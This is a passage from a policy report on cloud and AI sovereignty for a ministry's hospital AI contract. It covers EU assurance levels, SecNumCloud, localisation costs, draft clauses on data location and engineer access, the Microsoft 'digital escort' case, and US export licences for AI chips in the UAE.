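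The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would deal with location, staff and ownership together. It responds to a market in which three non-EU companies hold over 70% of European cloud business. The share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The proposal would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services, and member states would use risk assessments to decide which level each public use needs.

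The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria, which the table simplifies.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | In the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU |
| Customer data, including metadata | In the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | Data classed as sensitive must stay in the EU, without exception |
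| Staff | No general rule on location | In the EU; citizens available if the buyer asks | EU citizens, in the EU | EU citizens, in the EU |
| Support | May come from outside, with safeguards | Only from within the EU | From within the EU, by residents, and by no foreign-controlled firm | As level 3 |
| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed, with proof that it cannot lead to access or disruption | Barred, unless the Commission makes an exception for the country | Barred |

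All four levels require the provider to be legally established in the EU, which a foreign company can satisfy through a subsidiary. The decisive change comes at level 3, where foreign control becomes a reason for exclusion rather than a risk to manage. At level 2, a provider with an American parent must show that it has prevented the parent and the US government from reaching customer data. It must also show that the parent's control does not oblige it to apply foreign sanctions, unless EU or national law allows them. That second requirement would address a case like Khan's, but an American group may find it difficult to meet, because promises to customers do not exempt a company from its own country's sanctions law.

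Level 4 also requires that no foreign company have effective control over the design, maintenance or future development of the software components. The criteria do not cover hardware, so a service could reach a high level while running on American chips. They are also unclear on whether a model's weights count as software, so a buyer could not be sure whether a high level ruled out an American model.

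The location rules cover subcontractors that have a direct contract with the provider, so a subcontractor's own supplier may not be covered. At level 4, the duty to keep data in the EU applies only to data that a risk assessment has identified as sensitive. At the lower levels, the duty covers all customer data, but the buyer can waive it.

An outside auditing organisation would examine services at levels 2 to 4. The Commission suggests that auditors request evidence such as the street address of every site used for primary storage, backup, disaster recovery and logs. Auditors would also look at leases, asset registers, data-flow diagrams, access records and payroll. The Commission lists no such evidence for level 1. Much of the evidence would come from the provider, although an auditor can check a lease or a company register against outside records.

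The proposal was not yet law in late 2026. The Council's secretariat sent it to national delegations on 4 June, and both the Council and the Parliament must approve a text before it becomes law. On 11 November, Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported support among members of the Parliament for greater European control over essential technologies. A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still classed the proposal as legislation in progress. The ministry can use the criteria in its contract now, but it can't yet require an official certificate of any level.

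### SecNumCloud

France already has a scheme of this kind, SecNumCloud, a qualification run by its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the EU proposal as an attempt to scale up ideas that France tested in SecNumCloud. Under version 3.2 of the rules, from 2022, a provider must have its head office in the EU and must store and process customers' data there. No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. Approved evaluators inspect the service, and ANSSI decides whether to grant the qualification.

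SecNumCloud's numerical caps make it easier to apply than the EU's proposed test of control. Under the EU proposal, auditors would have to trace a provider's ultimate owners, read its rules for appointing directors, look for vetoes and consider influence through loans or commercial contracts. This takes longer and leaves more room for argument, but it could reveal that a foreign company with only a 10% stake dictates the provider's decisions through a loan. SecNumCloud addresses part of this problem by also restricting foreign shareholders' veto rights.

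Neither approach excludes American technology. In December 2025, ANSSI qualified S3NS, a French company controlled by Thales that runs a cloud built on Google's software. Because a French operator controls the machines, Google should have much less data to hand over if it is served with an American warrant. But S3NS still depends on Google for updates, and might fail the EU's level 4 software test for that reason. The ministry could treat a service like this as good protection against disclosure but weaker protection against a long interruption of supply.

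### Objections to the EU proposal

Critics from outside the EU consider the proposal discriminatory and worry about access to the market, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. An American provider could meet every technical standard and still lose level 3 contracts because of its owners. The European Commission replies that the scheme is transparent and non-discriminatory, and that companies from partner countries can take part if they meet the required level. Foreign-owned companies can reach level 2, and the Commission can open level 3 to a given country. But nationality of ownership does matter at level 3, and the better defence is that ownership determines which courts can give the provider orders, however well its systems are engineered.

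In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) make the opposite complaint, that the law would probably preserve the status quo. About 70% of public-sector activities would remain at level 1, because a public body could require a higher level only where this helped to preserve "public order". Level 2 would allow "sovereign cloud" products involving the large American companies. Irion and Warso want legislators to drop the public-order threshold, or at least define it broadly, and to make using several suppliers the default.

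The threshold may have a legal purpose. The World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement lets members depart from equal treatment where necessary to protect public order, so a wider rule would be easier to challenge. A sudden requirement to use EU providers everywhere would also leave public bodies competing for limited capacity, since those providers have about 15% of the market. Still, Irion and Warso seem right about the likely effect on purchasing. If most contracts stay at a level that the dominant companies can already meet through European subsidiaries, most buyers have little reason to change supplier.

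A leading American AI model was abruptly suspended nine days after the Commission announced its plans, according to an analysis published by Mondaq, a legal news service. The suspension gave supporters of the proposal another argument. It is good evidence of dependence on foreign models, but weaker evidence for the assurance levels, because a European-owned data centre would also have lost a model whose maker had to withdraw it.

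### What localisation costs

Providers' surcharges are the clearest current figures for the cost of a location condition. OpenAI adds 10% for regional processing of eligible models released since 5 March 2026. Anthropic charges 1.1 times its standard price to keep inference in the United States, which raises the price of a million Claude Opus 4.8 input tokens from $5.00 to $5.50, according to its price list. If €3 million of the ministry's €10 million a year went on tokens, a 10% surcharge would add €300,000 a year, or 3% of the contract. OpenAI charges nothing extra for residency in ChatGPT Enterprise, although the general price may include the cost.

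These surcharges apply where the provider already has a data centre. Smaller countries might have to pay for a new one, and customers there may get fewer models. In August 2026, OpenAI offered only GPT-5.2, without image generation, for in-country ChatGPT inference in the United Arab Emirates. A hospital might lose more from a weaker model than from a 10% surcharge.

Older studies, using three different methods, found larger costs. *Quantifying the Cost of Forced Localization* (Leviathan Security Group, 2015) compared the published prices of cloud servers in different countries. It found that Brazilian companies limited to domestic providers would have paid 54% more on average than the lowest price worldwide, and companies limited to the EU up to 36% more. The comparison overstates the cost for buyers who would not have chosen the world's cheapest server, and it predates the current market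 for AI chips.

*The Costs of Data Localisation* (Bauer et al., 2014) estimated how data rules raise costs in different industries and put the results into a standard model of the world economy. In the simulation, rules that the EU had adopted or was considering lowered its GDP by 0.4%, and economy-wide localisation lowered it by 1.1%. The rules behind these figures included privacy requirements as well as restrictions on location.

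Cory and Dascoli (2021), in *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally*, scored how restrictive each country's data rules were and statistically related the scores to economic results. A one-point rise in the score was associated with a 7% fall in the volume of trade, a 2.9% fall in productivity and a 1.5% rise in prices in industries that depend on data, over five years. Countries that restrict data may differ in other ways that affect trade, so the data rules may not have caused the whole difference.

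All three studies concern rules for a whole economy, so they offer little evidence of the cost of one public contract. The ministry could learn more by asking each bidder for two prices, one with the location clause and one without. The difference would also show which bidders already have the required capacity.

### The ministry's clause

A clause for the ministry could read as follows. The schedules would contain addresses and names that may change during the four years.

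1. **Data covered.** "Ministry data" means prompts, outputs, uploaded files, fine-tuning data and the resulting weights, search indexes, caches, safety logs, backups and support records. It includes metadata and anything derived from these items, encrypted or not.
2. **Place.** The provider shall store and process ministry data only at the addresses in Schedule A, all of which are in the country. Processing includes text extraction, filtering, inference and human review.
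3. **Access from abroad.** Allowing a person or program outside the country to read ministry data counts as moving it abroad.
4. **Exceptions.** Only the billing totals and business contact details listed in Schedule B may leave the country.
5. **Shortage of capacity.** If the listed sites cannot handle a request, the provider shall delay or refuse it and shall not send it elsewhere.
6. **Changes.** The provider shall not enable a feature, add a site or appoint a subcontractor that affects the location of ministry data without the ministry's written approval. These terms prevail over the provider's standard terms and bind subcontractors at every tier.
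7. **Foreign orders.** Before signing, the provider shall list every state whose courts can compel it or its parent companies to disclose data. If it receives an order, it shall refer the authority to the ministry, contest the order by all reasonable legal means and disclose no more than the law requires. It shall inform the ministry at once unless the law forbids this.
8. **Records.** For each request, the provider shall record the site, machine and model version, without the text, and keep the record for 12 months. It shall report any departure from this clause within 24 hours of discovering it.

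The term on access from abroad is needed because even a strict storage promise does not stop people in other countries from accessing the data. Microsoft's *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services* describes staff outside the EU accessing data stored inside it. In 2025, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million in a case about remote access from China.

If the provider refuses requests when capacity runs short, a doctor may have to wait at the busiest hour of the day. The ministry could send urgent requests to its own standby machines and accept a somewhat weaker model for those minutes. Without the term, a provider would have good commercial reasons to use spare machines abroad, as Microsoft does with flex routing.

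The ministry can check some of this itself by comparing the provider's request records with its own. If the hospitals sent 41,000 requests on Tuesday and the provider recorded 40,200, the other 800 need an explanation. Matching totals would not reveal a second copy made after a request arrived, and technical proof of location also has limits.

The term on foreign orders depends most heavily on the provider's honesty. Under a secrecy order, the provider could comply fully with the term without telling the ministry about the order. The list of states that can compel disclosure is therefore the most useful part of the term, because the ministry receives the list while it can still choose another bidder.

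## Restricting administrator access

The ministry's location clause counts reading data from abroad as moving it abroad. The ministry can therefore bring a claim after a breach, but the clause does not stop an engineer from logging in. To prevent such logins, the contract has to restrict administrator access.

### How an engineer reaches a customer's system

Most repairs follow similar steps, though the details vary by provider. Suppose the model starts returning empty answers to one hospital at two in the morning.

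1. **Ticket.** The hospital, or an automatic alarm, opens a support ticket. A support worker looks first at measurements such as error counts and memory use, which should contain no patient text.
2. **Temporary rights.** If the measurements do not explain the fault, an engineer requests administrator rights on the affected machines and gives a reason. A colleague or an automatic rule approves the request, and the system issues a credential that expires after a set time.
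3. **Session.** The engineer connects through a gateway, a machine that relays commands to the machines behind it. The engineer can then read logs, restart programs, copy the contents of memory and install a fix.
4. **Log.** The gateway records who connected and when, and ideally every command.

Patient text can appear during the session even if nobody is looking for it. A program that crashes may leave a copy of its memory for engineers to study, including the prompts it was handling. An engineer investigating an intermittent fault may also switch on detailed logging, which will then record doctors' questions.

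The engineer can do all this from another country. The session carries keystrokes one way and text or a picture of the screen the other, so someone 8,000 kilometres away can read a record stored only in the ministry's capital. The provider could still truthfully say that the file had never left the country.

Cloud providers use deployment tools that have permanent rights to install software on thousands of machines. An engineer who changes the code that such a tool installs can alter all of those machines without logging in to any of them. A contract that restricts only logins therefore does not cover this kind of access.

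### Eight restrictions

The table lists the usual restrictions in rough order of strength. A contract can combine them, and a badly run strong restriction may protect less than a well-run weak one. The delays are estimates because they depend on how the provider staffs its support.

| Restriction | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost in repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in a named country | Logins from abroad | Orders from a foreign parent; advice dictated from abroad; dishonest local staff | Little by day; hours at night without a local night shift |
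| Nationality or clearance rules | Access by people a hostile state could easily pressure, or who fail a background check | Cleared people who are dishonest or lack the skill | Longer waits for a qualified person; weeks to clear a replacement |
| Customer approval of each session | Sessions the customer does not know about | Misleading requests; access that bypasses the approval tool | Minutes if an approver is on duty; until morning if not |
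| Time-limited rights | Later use of forgotten or stolen rights | Anything done before the rights expire | Minutes, plus a new request if the repair overruns |
| Two-person approval | One engineer acting alone | Collusion, or a colleague who approves everything | The time it takes to find a second person |
| Supervised sessions | Misuse that the supervisor recognises | Commands the supervisor does not understand | Slower work throughout, and two people must be free |
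| Local operating company | Routine access by the parent's staff | The parent's ownership and its software updates | Long if only the parent's engineers understand the fault |
| Full disconnection | All remote access, and remote shutdown | Harmful updates; the customer's own staff | Hours or days, because people must carry logs out and fixes in |

A location rule and a citizenship rule exclude different people. A rule that staff must be in the United States allows a Chinese citizen working in Seattle and excludes an American working in Shanghai, while a citizenship rule may do the opposite. Location matters because a government can pressure people on its territory, and citizenship also matters if the government can pressure its citizens abroad, for example through their families. Citizenship rules may conflict with employment discrimination laws, so the ministry might prefer a background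 check that applies to everyone.

Customer approval is attractive because it lets the ministry decide for itself whether to allow access. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, available for Microsoft 365 and some other services, lets customers review and approve engineers' requests to access their data. The ministry would need to check whether the tool covers the service running its model, and whether it applies during emergencies and when a court demands data. The approver also sees only what the engineer chose to write in the request, so "Check memory on server 12" could describe a legitimate repair or conceal the theft of prompts.

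Someone must also be available at all hours to approve access requests. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes about five people working 35 hours each. At an assumed €80,000 per person, that would cost the ministry €400,000 a year, or 4% of the contract price. Giving the job to staff who already work nights at a hospital's IT desk would cost much less, though they would need training to recognise requests they should refuse. Roger Halbheer of Microsoft thinks loss of speed is the drawback of sovereignty that most organisations underestimate, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Sovereignty vs. security*. Microsoft has an interest in that argument, but delays would still affect a hospital waiting for a repair at night. The ministry could ask each bidder for its repair times over the past year, with and without the proposed restrictions.

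A local operating company moves the engineers and their managers into a separate legal entity. Workday, an American maker of personnel and finance software, announced an Irish one in November 2026. Shepherd (2026), in *Workday to spin up new EU entity to safeguard Sovereign Cloud service*, reports that it will run Workday's European service under a board of Workday executives who are EU citizens. Workday also promises "structural safeguards" to keep the board's decisions independent. The directors may well refuse an improper request from head office, but they are still executives of the same group. A company under separate ownership, such as the Thales-controlled S3NS in France, has less reason to comply.

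Some AI services can now run without a connection to their supplier. Microsoft offers a version of Azure Local, its cloud software for customers' own data centres, that works this way. Its Foundry Local product, which runs AI models on the same kind of site, can also work offline. No engineer abroad can log in to an offline machine. But the ministry would have to employ people able to repair it, and would still depend on Microsoft for new versions and security fixes. Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) describes this as a gap between operational control and independence from the supplier. An update carried in on a disk can also contain the same flaw or hidden instruction as one sent over a network.

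### Encryption keys held by the customer

Providers often present customer-held keys as a way to restrict administrator access, because an administrator cannot read an encrypted file without the key. In October 2026, Microsoft made generally available a feature that lets customers keep their root keys outside its cloud. According to *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026), customers can hold these keys in a hardware security module that they own and operate, or leave them with a trusted third party. The module is built to use keys without revealing them.

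Services of this kind normally use two layers of keys. The cloud service encrypts each file with its own data key, then has that key encrypted with the root key. To open the file, the service sends the encrypted data key to the ministry's module. The module decrypts the key and sends it back, and the service uses it to decrypt the file. If the ministry disconnects the module, the service cannot open any more files once any data keys it has kept in memory expire.

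Encryption protects stored files well, so neither a thief nor a court that obtains a disk can read it without the key. It does not protect text during ordinary inference, because the language model needs readable text. The model splits a prompt into tokens, turns each token into numbers and multiplies those numbers by its weights. Encrypted text looks random, so the same steps would produce nonsense. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are still far slower than ordinary inference.

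A new prompt may not involve the ministry's key, because it travels over an encrypted connection that ends on the provider's machines. The root key matters only if the service later stores a copy of the prompt. Even for stored files, the module's log would record that the cloud service requested a key, but not whether a doctor or an administrator then read the decrypted file. Microsoft lists confidential computing, which is meant to protect data during processing, as a separate measure from external keys.

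Customer-held keys also create new ways for the service to fail. If the ministry's module breaks down, the provider cannot open the search index or restore a backup until somebody repairs it. If the ministry loses the root key and has no copy, the files encrypted under it cannot be recovered. The ministry should keep a second module in another building and practise switching to it.

### The digital escort case

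In July 2025, ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The systems held highly sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. Department rules allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to access such data, so Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, whom it called "digital escorts", enter the engineers' commands.

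Indy Crowley, who dealt with federal officials for Microsoft, told ProPublica that the department had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He thought the extra labour would make the move to the cloud too expensive for the government, and described escorts as "the path of least resistance". In a typical session, an engineer in China took on a ticket, an escort in the United States picked it up, and the two met on Microsoft's video-call service. The engineer explained the job briefly and sent commands, which the escort pasted into the federal system.

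Insight Global, one of the contractors that supplied escorts, had a team of about 50 that handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft's staff in China. Its job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and specific technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have".

Supervision failed as a safeguard because many escorts could not judge what they were typing. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the scheme, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escort "would have no idea". US guidance on maintenance in restricted offices already called for technically qualified escorts, but Microsoft's contractors recruited mainly for security clearances. Erickson saw the arrangement as providing "a recording and a witness". A recording helps investigators afterwards, but an engineer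 may need only one session to install a backdoor.

More skilled escorts would have helped, but they would have cost more. Erickson also said that only the people who work on a Microsoft service know how to fix it. An escort who could follow every command could nearly do the repair, and would presumably expect an engineer's salary, which would use up much of the savings Microsoft wanted.

Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it trained the escorts. It also pointed to automated code reviews, monitoring and an internal check on requests. These other safeguards may have caught things that an escort missed. Pradeep Nair, a former vice-president who helped develop the scheme, considered the remaining risk minimal. ProPublica reported no attack by an escorted engineer, though it noted that it is hard to know whether one happened.

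When a federal official objected to foreign staff, Crowley asked who had written the code in products that the government bought from companies such as IBM. The official could not say for certain that only US citizens had worked on it. Crowley's point is fair, since a ban on foreign logins does not remove the influence of foreign engineers who helped write a system's code. But a company can test and review a product for months before release, whereas an escort had only a few moments to look at a command before running it on a live system.

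Several people warned that the arrangement was risky, including a former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy and a project manager involved in hiring the first escorts. Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline in 2024. The inspector general of the department's IT agency interviewed him under oath, then closed the case and passed it to the agency's management.

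The department had approved a security plan that mentioned escorts, but senior officials said they had not known about the practice. ProPublica obtained the 125-page plan for 2025, which states about two-thirds of the way through that screened operators escort "non-screened personnel". It does not mention China or say that those personnel could be foreigners working abroad. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called this a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". Microsoft had hired and paid the outside assessor, Kratos. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos denied that payment influenced its assessments.

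Before it signs, the ministry should require a list of every country from which anyone may see or influence its systems, including people who only give advice during a session.

### The Pentagon's new rules

In July 2025, Microsoft announced it would stop using China-based engineers for the Defense Department's cloud. ProPublica then found that Microsoft had used a similar arrangement for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and the company indicated it would make the same change there. Amazon and Oracle said they used no staff in China for federal customers. Google said it had no escort programme, and that the staff supporting its sensitive systems met US location, citizenship and clearance requirements. If these statements are accurate, large providers could serve the government without engineers in China, which weakens the cost argument for using them.

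In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to Microsoft over a "breach of trust". ProPublica describes this as milder than a cure notice, which can lead to contract termination. Hegseth also opened an investigation into the China-based engineers and ordered a new outside audit. The department did not respond when ProPublica asked about both inquiries in December. A July memorandum had separately required officials to review how cloud providers guard against their own staff, according to GovWin IQ's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors* (2025).

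Hegseth had written that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. The rules the department issued in September were less strict. ProPublica reported that they let providers use staff from "non-adversarial countries" if the escorts are technically qualified in the system concerned. Providers must also keep logs that identify the escort and the escorted engineer, the country of origin, the commands and any changed settings. Requiring qualified escorts addresses the main weakness of the old scheme. The logs are also useful, but only if someone who understands the commands reads them.

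Congress added a stricter ban to the annual defence policy law, which President Trump signed in December 2025. According to ProPublica, the law requires the defence secretary to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) points out that the ban applies even when an American supervises them. The secretary had to brief congressional committees by 1 June 2026 and must then do so every year for three years.

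Accounts of the ban differ on whom it covers. GovWin IQ says it applies to citizens of the listed countries, while Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) says it applies to people physically located in certain nations. Only the first description would cover a Chinese citizen working in Seattle, so a contractor employing one would need to check the statute itself.

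The phrase "indirect access" matters most for anyone drafting a similar condition, because Microsoft's defence was that its engineers had no direct access. An earlier House proposal, Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), defined the phrase broadly to include receiving technical information about a system, such as its configuration, network layout, security controls, data schemas or access logs. Under that definition, the engineers in China would have had indirect access even if they never saw a military file. In a hospital, the same definition could stop a foreign specialist from receiving an error report, so the ministry needs a way to approve harmless exceptions.

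### Microsoft's Data Guardian

European customers worry more about access from the United States than from China. In June 2025, Microsoft offered them a form of supervision called Data Guardian, which it introduced in *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*. Microsoft said that employees living in Europe would approve and monitor in real time all remote access by its engineers to the European systems, and that a tamper-evident ledger would record this access. Its 2026 progress report, *One year on*, still described approval by staff living in Europe.

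On 20 October 2026, Microsoft announced that a "trusted European partner" will oversee its engineers' remote logins to customers' production systems, the ones in live use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*). The service is for customers in the EU and the European Free Trade Association. A tool called Production Touch Ledger will keep the records of access.

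An outside partner is an improvement on a Microsoft employee in Dublin, who may find it hard to refuse a request that head office considers urgent. But the power to oversee a login is weaker than the power to refuse it. Under the 2025 description, a Microsoft employee in Europe had to approve access, which implies that the employee could refuse. A partner might have the same power, or might only be able to watch and complain. The ministry should get a written answer on whether the partner can block a session before it begins and end one that has started. It should also ask who pays the partner and who can replace it. In either version, Microsoft or its partner makes the decision, so a ministry that wanted its own veto would need Customer Lockbox or a special contract term.

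The partner could also repeat the mistake of the escort scheme, because its staff will be watching engineers who know the systems much better than they do. Being based in Europe does not give the staff that knowledge. The ministry should ask what qualifications they have and how many sessions one person watches at a time.

A tamper-evident ledger typically works by giving each entry a short digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it. If someone later alters an old entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. Someone who controls the whole ledger could recalculate them all, so an outsider needs to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. Even then, checking the fingerprints can prove only that nobody has changed the entries. If an engineer reached a machine by a route that the ledger did not cover, the access would not be recorded.

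The ministry would therefore still rely on Microsoft to send every login through the controlled route and define what counts as a login. It would also have to trust Microsoft's software updates, which can change a system without anyone logging in. Microsoft describes Data Guardian as a control on its own engineers, so a ministry that used Claude in Foundry would need a separate commitment covering Anthropic's engineers.

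### The ministry's access clause

The following clause would sit beside the location clause and use its definition of ministry data.

1. **Access covered.** "Access" means any way in which a person or program can read ministry data, change the machines or software that handle it, or learn how they are configured. Watching a session and telling someone else what to type both count. The clause binds the provider, its parent companies, the model's maker and subcontractors at every tier.
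2. **People.** Only people named in Schedule C may have access, and only while they are in the country. The schedule gives each person's employer, usual place of work and qualifications. The ministry may approve sending a specific technical report to a specialist abroad if it contains no ministry data.
3. **Temporary rights.** Nobody shall hold permanent administrator rights. The provider shall grant rights for one task on named machines, and they shall expire after two hours.
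4. **Approval.** Before a session starts, a second qualified engineer at the provider and the ministry's duty officer shall each approve it. If the duty officer does not answer, the request fails.
5. **Supervision.** A supervisor whom the ministry has accepted shall watch any session that could expose readable ministry data. The supervisor must understand each command before the engineer runs it, and may end the session at any time.
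6. **Software changes.** The provider shall test each update on machines that hold no ministry data. Two people named in Schedule C shall approve it before any person or program installs it.
7. **Records.** The provider shall send a record of each session, including every command, to a store that the ministry controls. It shall do so while the session is running and shall remove patient text from the record.
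8. **Emergencies.** The provider may proceed without the duty officer's approval only if the service has failed or is under attack, delay would endanger patients, and the duty officer has not answered calls on two separate lines for 15 minutes. A second engineer from Schedule C shall then act as supervisor. The session shall end after one hour, and nobody may open stored records, copy ministry data or switch off logging. The ministry and the health-data regulator shall receive an automatic alert at the start and a written explanation within 24 hours. After three such sessions in 12 months, this exception lapses until the ministry renews it in writing.
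9. **What is not an emergency.** A shortage of staff or computing capacity, a missed deadline and an order from a foreign authority do not count.

The emergency term suspends the duty officer's approval and lets the provider supply the supervisor, but all other conditions still apply. Without a limit on the number of uses, an engineer could call every awkward fault an emergency, and the ministry would have to dispute each one afterwards. The limit of three one-hour sessions allows at most three hours of emergency access a year. If a fourth emergency occurs and the duty officer still cannot be reached, the hospitals can switch to the ministry's standby machines until someone answers.

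Providers will probably resist the term on software changes most, because a large provider installs the same updates for thousands of customers and won't want to wait for one ministry's approvers. Delaying an update can also be dangerous if it closes a security hole. The ministry could accept the provider's normal release process for shared software in return for a description of each update, and keep the stricter rule for the machines that run its model. The ministry would then have to trust the provider's review of the shared code.

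The duty officer could test part of the clause by refusing a harmless access request every few months. If the provider repairs the fault anyway and no session appears in the ministry's records, the engineers may have another way in, and the ministry should ask how they made the repair.

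## Setting conditions on data centres with export-controlled chips

The ministry's location and access clauses bind the provider by agreement. The government of the country that supplied the provider's chips may also set conditions on their use. The United States requires a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to certain countries or companies, and it can attach conditions on how the buyer runs its data centre. These might specify the building, bar certain people from entering it and forbid the operator to train models for certain customers.

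These terms apply abroad because US export law still covers the goods after they leave the United States. It covers the first shipment, any later shipment between two foreign countries, and a change of user or use within one foreign country, which the regulations call an in-country transfer. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur that bought its chips from a dealer in Singapore may therefore need the US government's permission to use them for a different purpose.

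Many of the rules refer to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The chip rules treat Macau the same way.

### The rental gap

For years, companies barred from buying American chips could still rent access to them. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, advised that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside its regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau likewise held that letting a foreign user run software on an American server was not an export if the user could not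 download it.

The advice became a problem after October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Singapore-based Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia, then sold the computing capacity to large Chinese technology companies. US officials have also been investigating whether Megaspeed broke the controls on the chips themselves. The rental business could operate without breaking those controls, because the chips never had to enter China.

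Until November 2026, the government's main way to restrict remote use was to write a limit into an individual licence, as it did for Microsoft in the United Arab Emirates.

### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. The partnership needed advanced chips in the UAE, but the US government wanted safeguards first because a House of Representatives committee had found that G42 had "extensive ties" to Chinese companies involved in surveillance and military research.

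Microsoft and G42 signed an assurance agreement, worked out with the US and Emirati governments, that Microsoft described as binding. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. This spares the US government from suing in an Emirati court, but it leaves much of the enforcement to Microsoft, which has invested in G42 and whose president sits on G42's board.

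G42 also tried to show that it had cut its ties with China. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that G42 said it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7–2 billion. Microsoft officials told the CSIS researchers, who visited the country in late 2024, that Microsoft staff had watched Huawei equipment being removed. G42 also sold its Chinese investments, but Bloomberg reported that they went to a fund overseen by the same national security adviser. This sale would have met a licence condition that required only that G42 sell its Chinese shares, without changing who controlled them.

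The US government approved an export licence for a Microsoft-operated site in September 2024, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop*. Microsoft had to keep out personnel from D:5 countries, anyone under US Treasury sanctions and anyone on the Entity List, a US register of organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. For China, this excluded people physically in the country, the Chinese government and employees of any organisation headquartered there. The licence also prohibited using the site to train models for people from D:5 countries.

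This wording, if Axios' sources described it fully, leaves two gaps. The exclusion would not cover a Chinese citizen working for Microsoft in Abu Dhabi, because it depends on location and employer. A Chinese company could also run an already trained model at the site, because the prohibition covers only training. The licence itself may address both gaps, but US law generally keeps licences confidential, so outsiders cannot check.

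The CSIS researchers toured one of G42's data centres. G42 and Microsoft representatives told them that the site's security matched ordinary US commercial standards, and the researchers found no evidence to the contrary. Visitors cannot see on a tour who is using the chips over the network, and CSIS warns that computing power could be diverted even while the hardware is secure.

The building's owner is another party involved. CSIS identifies Khazna as the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE. G42 owned 60% of Khazna, and the other 40% belonged to e&, a state-owned telecommunications company that still works with Huawei. A licence that binds Microsoft as operator would need terms that Microsoft can impose on its landlord, such as rules on who may enter the plant rooms and who maintains the network cables.

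Later licences covered more computing power. In November 2025, Microsoft said that the Biden administration's licences had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, and that new licences from that September allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft used the A100, an older chip, as a unit of measurement, and most of the additional computing power would come from far newer models. Also in November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

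That authorisation made G42, rather than Microsoft, answerable to the US government. Microsoft's headquarters, senior managers and most of its assets are within reach of US courts. G42's are not, so the main sanction against it is the threat to stop selling it chips. This threat is strong while G42 wants to expand, but would weaken if G42 had all the chips it needed.

| Matter | Public | Not public |
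|---|---|---|
| The 2024 assurance agreement | Its existence, its parties and executives' descriptions of it | The text |
| The September 2024 licence | The limits on personnel and training, from anonymous sources | The text and the exact chips covered |
| Microsoft's chips in the UAE | Totals up to late 2025, converted into A100s | How many of each model, and how Microsoft converted them |
| Compliance | Statements by the companies and accounts by visitors | The findings of any US inspection |

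### The validated end-user programme

Negotiating a separate licence for each large shipment is slow. In autumn 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security opened its validated end-user programme to data centres. The bureau would examine a data centre once, and suppliers could then ship chips to it without individual licences.

Applicants to the programme had to describe their customers, physical and network security, suppliers and procedures for preventing diversion. They also had to report regularly and accept on-site reviews by US officials. Inspections abroad usually need consent from both the operator and the host government. Under the programme, operators gave their consent in advance and could lose their status if they later refused entry.

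It is unclear whether the programme survives in this form. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 rewrote it as part of a worldwide licensing system. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), approved data centres would have had to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. The original programme predates the Diffusion Rule, so it may have survived the rescission, but an operator should ask the bureau which terms now apply before building a project around them.

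### The November 2026 rule

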